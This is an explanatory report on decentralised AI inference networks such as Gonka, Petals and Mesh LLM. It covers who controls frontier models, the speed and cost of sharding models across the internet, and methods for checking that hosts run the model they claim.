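# Decentralised AI Inference Networks: Can They Weaken Central Control of Frontier Models, and How Could They Be Governed?

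## What are decentralised inference networks, and what is there to control?

A decentralised inference network runs AI models on hardware with many independent owners. Depending on the network's entry requirements, a gamer with one good graphics card, a firm that used to mine cryptocurrency or a small data-centre operator can contribute machines. A shared protocol (a set of rules in software) divides the work among the machines, checks it and pays for it. Most people instead use AI by sending requests to one company, which runs the model on machines it owns or rents and sets the terms for everybody. Supporters of the networks hope to weaken that company's control. Regulators have reason to be uneasy about this, since rules for AI services usually assume there is a company that can obey them.

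A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers. Inference is the later step in which a computer runs a user's text through the weights to produce an answer. (Google Cloud's *Overview of getting inferences on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* uses the word for the answer itself, "the output of a trained machine learning model".) Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, uses a great many chips for weeks or months. One inference usually takes seconds or minutes, and anyone with the weights and enough memory can perform it. Decentralised inference networks depend on this difference. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, start from the observation that designers' workstations, gamers' computers and laboratory machines sit idle for much of the day,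 while good models are now free to download.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers that they or their partners control, and customers only send text in and get text back. These are closed models. Other developers publish the weights of their models, which makes them open-weight, although the developer may still keep the training data private and attach a licence. Decentralised networks run open-weight models because a developer that wants to keep its weights secret will not normally copy them onto strangers' machines.

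### One request, from the user and back

Gonka is a network with its own cryptocurrency (GNK). Its documentation is detailed enough to follow a single request through the network. Suppose a programmer wants a summary of a long contract.

She first chooses a broker from a public list. A broker runs a gateway, the website or programming interface through which requests enter the network. She registers, receives a key, and changes the web address and model name in her software, which otherwise works as it would with OpenAI. According to Gonka's *Developer Quickstart*, each broker sets its own prices, payment methods, usage limits, choice of models and rules for handling data. The broker knows her account and can normally read her prompt and the answer. It resells inference and earns the difference between what it charges her and what the network charges it.

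Gonka's *Run your own gateway* describes how the broker's gateway locks a deposit on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), pays from it as machines do the work, and gets the unused part back. Only accounts on an approved list can open such a deposit, and changing the list takes a vote. A newcomer can avoid the vote by working through OpenBroker, a service that already has an approved account, but then depends on that service. This is much more restrictive than the design in Gonka's *Architecture*, in which the user picks a machine at random and that machine passes the job to another at random. Gonka presents the approved list as a safeguard until the protocol itself can validate requests.

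Next the request reaches a host, the person or firm whose hardware runs the model. Gonka's software distributes requests among hosts in proportion to the computing power each has demonstrated. The host's machine must process the text of the contract to summarise it, and on ordinary hardware the host can read that text too, as Lin and Zhang warn. The host doesn't need the programmer's name, because its payment comes from the broker's deposit. A Gonka host chooses which of the network's approved models to run. Not everyone can be a host, because each inference server needs at least 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, as much as four of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 data-centre chips.

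Hosts have a second source of income. Roughly once a day, the network issues a fixed amount of new GNK and divides it among hosts according to the computing power each proved in a short test. Gonka's *FAQ* adds that a host must lock up coins as collateral to collect its full share. A host's earnings therefore depend on the coin's value as well as what users pay.

The answer goes back through the gateway to the programmer before any validator checks it. Validators are participants that check hosts' work and influence their pay. On Gonka, they are other hosts, which re-run a random share of jobs and compare the results. They need the prompt to repeat a job, so a second stranger may see the contract. A host that cheats can lose its rewards for the day and part of its collateral.

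This check establishes whether the host ran the right model honestly, not whether it should have answered the request. A host that faithfully computes a reply to a criminal request still passes, so the claim that a network "verifies every host" does not mean that anyone is watching for misuse.

### The same roles in fewer hands

Gonka is one of several designs. Lin and Zhang distinguish a requester, a gateway, a worker (their word for a host), an auditor who checks results and a settler who releases payment. Nothing requires different parties to fill these roles, and Lin and Zhang expect one operator to hold several of them at the start. Their live example, BeeNet, issues no cryptocurrency. Its operator runs the audits, holds earnings back for seven days and pays contributors 70 per cent of the price in internal credits.

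The gateway sends out the jobs, so it decides how many requests a machine handles at once, and therefore whether the host makes money. BeeNet charges 8 US cents per million tokens of output (a token here is a word or a piece of one), of which the machine's owner gets 5.6 cents. Lin and Zhang estimate that a 350-watt card uses 7.8 cents of electricity to produce a million tokens if it handles one request at a time, and 1.9 cents if it handles enough requests together to quadruple its speed. The host loses money in the first case and makes some in the second.

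Chutes, a service on the Bittensor network, combines roles even more tightly. *HadAgent* (2026) explains that validators on Bittensor score what hosts produce, and that these scores determine how newly issued coins are divided. Hosts on Chutes are anonymous and can join without permission, but a central validator and interface server relays requests, builds the software packages that hosts run, and removes any host that fails a check. Users can also be nearly anonymous, since they need only a username to sign up.

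Chutes also offers an exception to the rule that the gateway and host can read everything. Some of its hosts use a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a chip whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter. Chutes' *End to End Encrypted AI Inference with Post Quantum Cryptography* describes a scheme in which software on the user's machine encrypts the prompt, the company's servers pass it along unread, and only the isolated area decrypts it. This is the company's own account of its product. If it is accurate, the gateway can still identify which account sent a request but cannot read the request, which protects privacy but makes it harder to monitor for misuse at the gateway.

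Lin and Zhang suggest judging how decentralised a network is by asking about four powers separately: who owns the computers, who records what happened, who judges the work and who releases the money. They class BeeNet as being at the stage where only ownership of the computers has passed to outsiders, but they could not confirm even that from outside the network. All 32 of their test requests came back with the same hardware label, so they learned nothing about how independent owners' machines behave.

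### Four arrangements under one word

Writers use "decentralised" for arrangements that have little in common beyond a number of computers in different places.

Machines can be far apart and still be under central control. Google and every other large provider serve models from many data centres, but each company can change the price of its service, keep the logs or switch it off. TensorOpera is a less obvious case. The platform spreads its work over varied graphics chips in different locations, but *HadAgent* describes it as centrally orchestrated.

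Some ordinary cloud firms that host open-weight models are also called decentralised. Contrary Research's *Together AI*, for example, calls the company "a decentralized platform connecting users to a network of high-end GPU chips". According to Sacra's *Together AI becomes hybrid GPU operator*, the company began by renting capacity from two specialised cloud firms, CoreWeave and Lambda, and repackaging it for start-ups, and now has its own data-centre capacity in Maryland and Sweden. It is a conventional business with a name, an address and contracts. The label has some basis, since a customer who dislikes Together AI can find the same open model elsewhere. But customers have that freedom because the developer published the weights, and they would still have it if every host were a conventional cloud firm. Readers assessing any claim about how large or cheap "decentralised AI" has become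 need to check whether it counts firms like this.

This report covers networks of independently owned hosts. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) defines decentralised inference as researchers usually do, as computation spread over varied, independently operated machines that communicate across the public internet. One host may run the whole model, as on Gonka, or several may each hold a part of it, which is called sharding.

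Last, a person can run a model at home. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, point to the growing market for personal computers with built-in AI chips. Running a model at home is the most decentralised arrangement, but it involves no network, since the user is the only host and there is no gateway or validator. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, therefore treats local use as a gap in controls that work through commercial providers. Local use is also the right baseline for judging what a network adds. A user who wants to escape supervision can already do so alone if the model fits on a laptop, so a network makes a difference to that user when the model is too big for their hardware at home.

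### Kinds of network

Networks of independent hosts differ in why the hosts take part and in what they sell. Petals is a volunteer network. People lend their graphics cards without pay to run a large model jointly, an arrangement that *SwarmHarness* (2026) likens to the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Gonka pays its hosts in a cryptocurrency token.

Akash is a hardware marketplace where customers rent machines from many providers and install what they like on them. It sells computing time, whereas Gonka sells a model's answers. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) similarly distinguishes access to decentralised computing providers from services that operate across many devices, and *SoK* (2024) describes another hardware marketplace, io.net. Customers on a hardware marketplace act as their own gateway, and there may be no intermediary who sees the prompts or knows which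 model is running.

A private pool links machines whose owners already trust one another. For example, a group of laboratories can use the Petals software to set up its own closed swarm and keep its data off strangers' computers.

### Five layers of control

A company's control of frontier models is easier to think about as five separate kinds of control, because a network might remove one without affecting the others.

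| Layer | What the holder can do | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Decide who gets the hardware, and how much | A few designers and manufacturers, above all Nvidia and TSMC; governments, through export rules; the large cloud firms that buy in bulk |
| Training | Decide which models come into existence and what they can do | A small number of developers with very large computing clusters |
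| Weights | Copy, alter or run a model | Closed models: the developer. Open-weight models: everyone with a copy |
| Serving | Accept, refuse, record and price requests | Closed models: the developer and its cloud partners. Open-weight models: any cloud firm, network or individual with suitable hardware |
| Rules of use | Say what users may do, and act against those who break the rules | Developers, through licences and usage policies; services, through their terms; lawmakers |

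The top two layers are the most concentrated. Singh and colleagues describe progress in AI as the work of a few large organisations with centralised data and computing power, and an inference network does not train frontier models. Regulation has also focused on training. Ansari notes that under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Both thresholds measure training, so neither places any duty on a host that only serves a model.

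For a closed model, one company usually controls the training, the weights, the serving and most of the rules of use. It can enforce its usage policy because it receives users' requests and can refuse to answer them or close accounts.

With an open-weight model, different parties can control these layers. Ansari notes that the developer who trains a model need not be the deployer who serves it, and that the user is a third party. The developer of an open-weight model can write a strict usage policy, but it does not see the requests sent to other people's machines. It loses control over the weights when it publishes them, and cloud firms and home users can then run the model just as networks can, so networks are not responsible for that loss. A network could plausibly change how the model is served, by replacing one accountable provider with many hosts who may not know whose requests they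 are answering.

Several parties set the rules of use on a network. On Gonka, hosts vote on which models the network supports, each broker writes its own terms, and the model's licence comes from a developer who may have no dealings with either. Some rules already take effect at the gateway, though so far they are mostly technical. Gonka's gateway software rejects requests that contain certain unsupported fields. In tests in May 2026, contributors to Gonka's FAQ found that two brokers cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, below the 4,096 that the software allowed. A gateway can therefore reject requests, but each broker decides whether to do so because of their content, and a user who is refused can try another broker.

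## How does a large model run on computers with many owners?

A network can serve a model in two ways. Each host can keep a whole copy of the model and answer requests alone, as hosts on Gonka do, or several hosts can each keep part of it and pass every request along a chain. The choice affects how large a model the network can offer, how long users wait and what hardware a host needs.

Mesh LLM, a program for pooling machines, can handle a request in three ways: run the model on the user's own machine, send the request to another machine that already has the whole model loaded, or split the model among several machines (McKelvey, 2026, *Mesh LLM*). The program's developer notes say that a machine with enough memory always runs the full model, so splitting is the fallback.

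### Whole copies

When each host holds a whole copy of the model, the internet adds little delay, because one host does all the computing for an answer and only text crosses the network. If data takes 50 milliseconds to travel each way, the answer starts a tenth of a second late, and the rest arrives as fast as the host can produce it. Adding hosts lets the network serve more people at once but not run a bigger model, because each host has to fit the whole model into its own memory.

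A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation, which rounds each number to save space, can reduce this to 4 bits per parameter, or 500 gigabytes. A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips has 640 gigabytes, so it can hold the entire quantised model with 140 gigabytes to spare.

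The host needs that spare memory to keep a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far, which it would otherwise have to compute again for each new token as it writes an answer. For a model the size of GPT-3, this cache takes 9.6 gigabytes for one conversation of 2,048 tokens, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023). Newer designs need less per token, but a host that serves dozens of people at once still needs room for dozens of caches.

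### One model across many hosts

Sharding splits a model across several hosts, so no single host needs enough memory for the whole model. A language model is a stack of layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next, so each host can hold a group of consecutive layers. Mesh LLM's *GLM 5.1 Q3 K M plus layers*, for example, is a quantised version of the open-weight model GLM-5.1, split into 79 layer files that total 334.7 gigabytes, or about 4.2 gigabytes per layer. A card with 20 gigabytes of usable memory can hold four layers, so 20 such cards can hold the model. Each machine downloads only the part it will serve, according to Conffab's *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?*, a summary of a talk about the project.

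A request then goes through the chain as follows:

1. The user's software turns the prompt into tokens, and each token into a list of numbers. The first host runs its layers on the whole prompt at once and sends the resulting numbers, which engineers call activations, to the second host.
2. Every other host does the same with its own layers. From the last host's output, the software picks the first token of the answer.
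3. That token goes back to the first host and through the entire chain to produce the second token, and so on until the answer is complete.

The hosts can't start on the second token until they have finished the first, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 300-token answer therefore has to cross the chain 300 times. (Engineers can also divide each individual layer among several chips. The chips must then exchange results within every layer, which works inside one server but is far too slow over the internet.)

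Splitting the trillion-parameter model among gaming cards with 20 usable gigabytes each takes 25 cards. The eight-chip server makes no internet hops, but this network makes 25 for each token, 24 between hosts and one back to the start. If a hop takes 50 milliseconds, the hops alone take 1.25 seconds per token, so a 300-token answer takes more than six minutes, not counting computation.

For a single conversation, the number of hops and the delay per hop matter much more than bandwidth, so a faster internet connection would barely help. In a model whose layers are 7,168 numbers wide, the activation for one token is about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, at which the activation takes about 2 milliseconds to send. The other 50 milliseconds per hop are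 delay, which depends on distance and on the equipment along the route.

In experiments with Petals, the volunteer network, longer network delays slowed generation more than reduced bandwidth did. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, on three servers with one A100 data-centre chip each. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit per second to 100 megabits slowed generation only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 slowed it further, to 1.23. When they divided the same chips into 12 smaller virtual servers, the same increase in delay cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57. By those figures, the longer delay added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 with twelve, so the added time per token grew roughly in line with the number of servers.

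Apart from the tricks below, the only ways to make sharding faster are therefore to use fewer, larger hosts or to place the hosts closer together. With two hosts of 250 gigabytes each and hops of 50 milliseconds, the hops would take only a tenth of a second per token. With 25 small hosts in the same city and hops of 5 milliseconds, they would take an eighth of a second.

A long chain is also fragile. If each of 25 hosts has a 99 per cent chance of staying online until an answer is finished, the chance that all of them do is only 78 per cent. When a host goes offline, its cache is lost. Petals therefore also keeps a record, on the user's machine, of what it sent to each host, so that a replacement can rebuild the cache. In a test with a smaller model, Borzunov and colleagues made one transfer in a thousand fail. Their method produced 7.76 tokens per second over 1,024 tokens, compared with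 0.48 when the answer was restarted after each failure.

### Getting more out of each trip

The calculation so far assumes one conversation, one token per trip and a model that uses all its weights for every token. Engineers have changed all three assumptions, with mixed results when the model runs over the internet.

Batching means processing many conversations together. A chip spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve every conversation in the batch. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) measured BLOOM's speed on eight A100 chips. The model produced 4.18 tokens per second with one conversation and 100.6 with 32 conversations together. Each user's speed fell to about 3.1 tokens per second, but the same hardware produced 24 times as many tokens in total.

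On a sharded model, the conversations in a batch also share each trip across the internet. Hosts can work on some conversations while others are in transit, although no answer arrives sooner. But 32 conversations send 32 times as much data as one, so bandwidth starts to matter. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* describes BloomBee, a successor to Petals. Its developers first measured the problem by running the older model LLaMA-30B in batches of 32 on three gaming cards, first in one data centre and then across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The cards sent 416 kilobytes at each hand-over. Network transfer took 18 per cent of the time in the data centre and 57 per cent across the three states. BloomBee compresses the activations and splits each batch so that computing and sending overlap. Together, these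 changes raised output by 76 per cent on a very slow link of 20 megabits per second.

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens in one trip through the network. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the hosts run the large model once to check all the guesses. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one that fails. In its standard form, this leaves the large model's output statistically unchanged, and *WANSpec* (2026) puts the usual speedup at two to three times. It also proposes running the draft models at sites whose hardware is too weak for the large one, so that small hosts could contribute. When the large model is split across hosts, the technique saves network trips as well as computing, as *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) points out.

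Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, express the saving as a formula. Let N be the number of hosts, t<sub>0</sub> the computing time per token, t<sub>1</sub> the delay per hop and k the number of tokens accepted per round. Producing k tokens normally takes

k(t<sub>0</sub> + (N − 1)t<sub>1</sub>),

and with speculation it takes

kt<sub>0</sub> + (N − 1)t<sub>1</sub>.

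The data travels through the hosts once instead of k times. Song and colleagues' best runs accepted about four tokens per round. If the trillion-parameter chain could do the same, each 1.25-second trip would yield four tokens, or roughly three tokens per second, which is a real improvement but still slow for someone waiting on the answer. Their measured speed-ups of up to 2.6 times come from 8-billion-parameter models on data-centre chips with very fast links, so they don't show how much a huge model on home connections would speed up. Some of the gain also comes from accepting unimportant guesses more leniently, so the output can differ from what the large model would have produced alone.

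Batching and speculation get in each other's way. Every guess has its own activation, and the hosts must send all of them, including those the check will reject. BloomBee's developers worked out the bandwidth above which speculation pays. Leaving out computing time, their condition becomes

bandwidth > B(C − a)D / ((a − 1)t),

where B is the number of conversations, C the number of guesses for each, a the number accepted, D the size of one activation and t the delay per hop. Suppose the draft model makes 16 guesses, of which the hosts accept four, with activations of 14 kilobytes and hops of 50 milliseconds. A single conversation then needs only about 9 megabits per second, which most homes have. A batch of 32 needs about 290. In BloomBee's own tests with batches of 32, speculation raised output by 1 per cent at 500 megabits per second and cut it from 95 to 75 tokens per second at 250. The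 software switches speculation off when the link is too slow.

Sparse models, or mixture-of-experts models, contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. One version of the Qwen model that Mesh LLM offers has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion per token, which greatly reduces the computing needed. The machines must still hold the whole model in memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the chain of machines doesn't get shorter. If anything, delay becomes a larger share of the total time. Sparse models mainly benefit machines with a lot of memory and modest processors.

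Each host can also hold some of the experts instead of some of the layers. But the model chooses experts again at every layer, so a token might have to visit another machine dozens of times. *DanceMoE* (2025) found that the delay at each layer rises sharply with the share of experts that run on remote servers. Mesh LLM's developer notes describe a split by experts with no traffic between machines. Each token can then use only the experts on its own machine, so the answer may not match the full model's.

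### Petals and the systems that followed

Petals showed in 2022 that volunteers' machines could run a very large model. The model, BLOOM, needed 352 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, or 44 graphics cards with 8 gigabytes each. Quantising it to 8 bits cut the number of cards to 22, which halved the delay, with almost no drop in scores on three standard tests. In a real-world trial, 14 small servers in homes and university laboratories across Europe and North America generated 0.83 tokens per second.

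Sharding helped people who had no adequate machine, but it was slower than running the model on one. A person with one good graphics card could instead keep the model in ordinary memory and swap layers in and out, but this would produce at most 0.18 tokens per second even with the best possible equipment. Petals was several times faster. However, three A100 chips in a single server produced 2.46 tokens per second, compared with 1.71 for the same chips in three servers with almost no delay between them.

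More recent systems are faster, but mostly under easier conditions. BloomBee's most realistic trial used one A100 GPU in California and gaming GPUs in New Jersey and Canada. It produced 108 tokens per second, compared with 89 for Petals on the same machines. This output was shared among 32 conversations, so each received about 3.4 tokens per second. Its developers say they are targeting work where nobody is waiting for the result, such as processing large sets of documents.

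The fastest reported speeds for a large sharded model come from the programmer who wrote Mesh LLM's splitting software, in a discussion on Hacker News. The Qwen model with 235 billion parameters produced 16 tokens per second on two machines in a home laboratory with a simulated delay of 5 milliseconds. A newer model, GLM 5.2, quantised mostly to 2 bits, produced about 10 tokens per second on two Mac Studio computers with 384 gigabytes of memory between them, joined by an ordinary network cable. The programmer said that splitting works well within a city but is "not super fast on global WAN", meaning across the worldwide internet. A delay of 40 milliseconds between the two Qwen machines would have roughly halved their speed.

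Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, ran Qwen3-32B on seven gaming cards about 10 milliseconds apart. They measured speed in completed requests rather than tokens. In the test with the widest gap between their system and an earlier one, theirs completed 0.40 requests per second and the earlier one 0.11. Their abstract mentions volunteer machines, but the ones they describe were in data centres. They report average response times of tens of milliseconds, which is too short for whole answers; they may have meant seconds.

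BlockTrain, which is mainly a method of decentralised training, would avoid a separate trip through the chain of machines for each token. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) use a type of model that produces a whole stretch of text in one pass. Over the public internet, three data-centre machines reached 24 tokens per second at 51 billion parameters, while a conventional chain on the same machines reached under 3. At 76 billion parameters, BlockTrain's speed fell to 4.45. Toth and Oprisa filled the models with random numbers for these timings, so the output was meaningless. The method also needs specially trained models, which rules out the open-weight models that people now want to run. The conventional chain's speed is more useful for judging today's networks.

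| System | Model | Hosts | Tokens per second for one conversation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 small servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 | Borzunov and colleagues |
| BloomBee | LLaMA-30B | 3 machines in California, New Jersey and Canada | about 3.4, with 32 conversations at once | *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* |
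| Conventional chain in the BlockTrain tests | Random weights | 3 data-centre machines on the public internet | 2.8–2.9 | Toth and Oprisa |
| Mesh LLM | Qwen, 235 billion parameters | 2 machines in one laboratory, simulated 5 ms delay | 16 | Hacker News |
| Mesh LLM | GLM 5.2, mostly 2-bit | 2 Mac Studios on one local network | about 10 | Hacker News |

Data centres can run large models much faster. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps new speed record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* reports up to 580 tokens per second for a version of Qwen with 397 billion parameters. A decentralised network can come close to such speeds if its hosts keep whole copies of the model on data-centre hardware and use the same kind of software. The slowness comes from sharding a model over the internet, not from decentralised ownership by itself.

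### What a host spends and earns

The economic case for these networks is that they use hardware that would otherwise sit idle. A gamer who already owns a graphics card gains from any income above the cost of electricity and wear. A company that buys chips to serve models must also recover the price of the chips and pay for a building and staff.

Businesses are trying to use this difference. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two start-ups, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, that offer owners close to the minimum wage for their computers' spare time. Both are aiming at smaller models, and Tom's Hardware calls their profitability unproven. Salad, an established rival, lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards active each day.

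Free hardware is of limited help because a gaming card in a chain produces so few tokens. BloomBee's developers priced a rented card at 56 cents an hour. Over a 20-megabit-per-second link, their figures work out at $7 to $12 per million tokens for LLaMA-30B. For a data centre, SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on MI355X* calculates 43 cents per million tokens for a much larger model, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second and each chip producing 967 in total. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X* gives 4 cents for a newer version on coding work done by AI agents.

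These prices are not directly comparable because the models, workloads and software all differ. Slow internet links also explain only part of the gap, since running BloomBee's software with the three cards in one data centre still costs about $4.50 per million tokens at the same rental price. Even if the cards were free, the electricity alone could exceed SemiAnalysis' full cost for GLM-5. The cheapest slow-link arrangement used two cards to produce about 170,000 tokens an hour. If the cards together draw 600 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that works out at about 53 cents per million tokens.

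Utilisation, the share of time a machine spends on paid work, also matters. In the 25-card chain, a host that computes for 5 milliseconds per token would be busy less than half a per cent of the time while serving one conversation. To be fully occupied, it would need more than 250 conversations at once and enough memory for all their caches. Lin and Zhang's electricity figures for BeeNet show the same problem on a single machine. Quiet periods are less of a problem for a gaming card than for a rented server because nobody is paying rent on the card, but its owner still earns nothing during them.

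Cryptocurrency can cover the shortfall. A Gonka host receives a share of newly issued coins, so it can make money even when there are few customers or they pay less than the service costs. A low price on such a network may therefore reflect a subsidy from whoever buys the coins, and it lasts only as long as they keep buying. The subsidy does little for small owners, because it rewards computing power and few of them could meet Gonka's memory requirement.

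### The advantage of large hosts

To reduce these delays, designers have become more selective about hosts. Parallax builds each chain within one region and from as few machines as possible. BloomBee leaves out any host whose connection would slow the others down. Mesh LLM excludes machines from a split if the round trip to them takes more than 80 milliseconds, which would rule out every link in the 25-card example. Each rule makes the service faster but reduces the number of people who can contribute.

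For the largest models, speed and cost therefore both favour hosts with data-centre hardware. These hosts need not be large companies. A university, a former cryptocurrency miner or a small firm can own an eight-chip server, so a network could still have several hundred independent hosts. But they would buy the same kinds of chip as the big cloud providers and be much less like the gamers people usually associate with decentralised AI. Specialised AI chips may also be a source of idle capacity. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of these chips, not counting gaming cards, at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025 and thought a significant fraction might be idle for long periods. Owners of ordinary computers can still run small models whole, draft tokens for larger ones, or process documents overnight.

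## How can users check what an unknown computer did?

When a user sends a prompt to a stranger's machine, the host may run a cheaper model than the one the user paid for, and it may read the prompt. The first risk, which Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also exists with ordinary cloud firms. A provider can swap in a smaller model, a more heavily quantised copy or an altered version, and can do so for only some requests, which makes the swap harder to notice.

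Poor output isn't always a sign of fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the developer Moonshot AI compared companies serving its Kimi K2 model, some reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. A bug could explain these low scores as easily as the use of a different model.

### Why honest machines disagree

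Users can run the same prompt on a trusted machine and compare the answers, but two machines that both run the model correctly often give different answers. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

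Graphics chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and even how many other requests the chip is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the two answers diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, although it was set to always pick the most likely token. Cai and colleagues tried 100 prompts on several commercial services with the same setting, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

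Special software can remove these differences when both machines have the same chip and run the same program, but the computers in a network of independent owners have many different chips and run many different programs. A check therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a cheating host can try to stay within that tolerance.

### Judging by the text alone

Users who see only the answers have the least evidence of what the computer did. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit quantised copies, using 10,000 texts from each version. The classifiers were right 48 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They also tried a statistical test that compares many answers from a provider with many from a reference copy. When a fifth of the provider's answers came from a quantised copy, the test flagged the provider about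 as often as it would flag an honest one.

TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) gets better results by allowing for legitimate differences in settings. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own hardware and scores how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An unusual but legitimate setting shifts all the scores together, so the method corrects for this shift and counts the answers that still look odd.

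The company tried this on 26 services that it had reason to think honest, with 200 requests per audit. No service had a false alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. The company then simulated cheating by replacing 10 per cent of the answers with another model's. In 13 of 16 such tests, an audit had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the change. However, audits never detected one older Qwen model under ordinary user settings, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when a quarter of the answers were replaced.

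An audit takes a few minutes on one graphics chip and costs less than 16 cents in service charges. But the two models in the test had only about 30 billion parameters. To audit a trillion-parameter model, the auditor would need a server big enough to run it.

### Running the job again

A network could send every request to three hosts and accept the majority answer. This would triple the computation, and two hosts with the same owner could outvote an honest one. Re-running a random sample of requests, as Gonka does, takes less computation. The checker already has the finished answer, so it can pass the whole text through the model at once instead of generating it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues note that checking this way often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

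Lin and Zhang calculate how many re-runs would make cheating unprofitable. A host gains nothing on average by cheating if

pd(B + E) ≥ g,

where p is the chance that the network audits a job, d the chance that an audit catches a cheat, B the host's deposit, E the unpaid earnings it would lose and g its gain from cheating on one job. Suppose a host does 2,000 jobs a day, pays no deposit and waits seven days for its money. It then has the price of 14,000 jobs at stake. If cheating saves at most the price of one job and audits catch nine cheats in ten, the network needs to check only one job in 12,600. Lin and Zhang double that for safety, which works out at about one re-run per host every three days. A busier host doesn't need more re-runs, because it has more to lose.

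The audits must also very rarely accuse honest hosts, since each mistake costs a host all its unpaid earnings. If honest hosts will tolerate losing 1 per cent of their income this way, audits can wrongly flag at most 0.9 per cent of honest jobs. Above that, no audit rate both deters cheats and keeps honest hosts. Rounding differences between chips, which can cause false flags, are therefore a serious problem for a network that punishes hosts automatically.

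The calculation covers hosts that cheat to save computing costs. A host with another motive, such as slipping faulty code into one customer's answers, might gain far more than the price of a job. Penalties also vary between networks. Gonka takes collateral for invalid work at most once per epoch (roughly a day), so a host loses no further collateral for a second offence in the same epoch.

The checker also needs the prompt, so in Lin and Zhang's design the service stores it with restricted access until the challenge period ends, then deletes it.

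### Fingerprints of the computation

A host can make checking more precise by sending some of the model's intermediate values along with the answer. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe a compact way to do this:

1. Every 32 tokens, the host takes the activations from the model's last layer and picks the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values least.
2. It packs their positions and values into a 258-byte code.
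3. The checker passes the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and works out the same values.
4. It accepts the answer if the two sets are close enough. For example, no more than 38 of the 128 values may differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size.

In honest runs across different chips and software, at most 28 values differed in this way. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. Producing the code took about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

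Ong and colleagues report no errors, but they chose their thresholds after looking at the same honest runs, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the method's fixed threshold does not detect quantisation.

A bigger gap is that fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A host could have a small model write the answer, run it once through the large model and send a valid fingerprint. The host would still save money, since running the large model once over a finished text is much cheaper than having it write the text.

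Karvonen and colleagues largely close this gap by having the user and the host agree in advance on the random numbers the model uses to choose tokens. There is then almost always only one correct next token, and in their tests the checker's choice matched the host's more than 98 per cent of the time. If the host substituted a small model, it would soon pick the wrong tokens. This check adds no computing for the host, and 300 tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly. A variant that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens, but it doesn't test how the host chose them.

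These results come from three models, with 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens for each set-up. For one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy fell when the checker had to accept answers from both A100 and H200 chips. The checker still caught 4-bit copies, but its standard score could no longer reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting.

### Disputes and mathematical proofs

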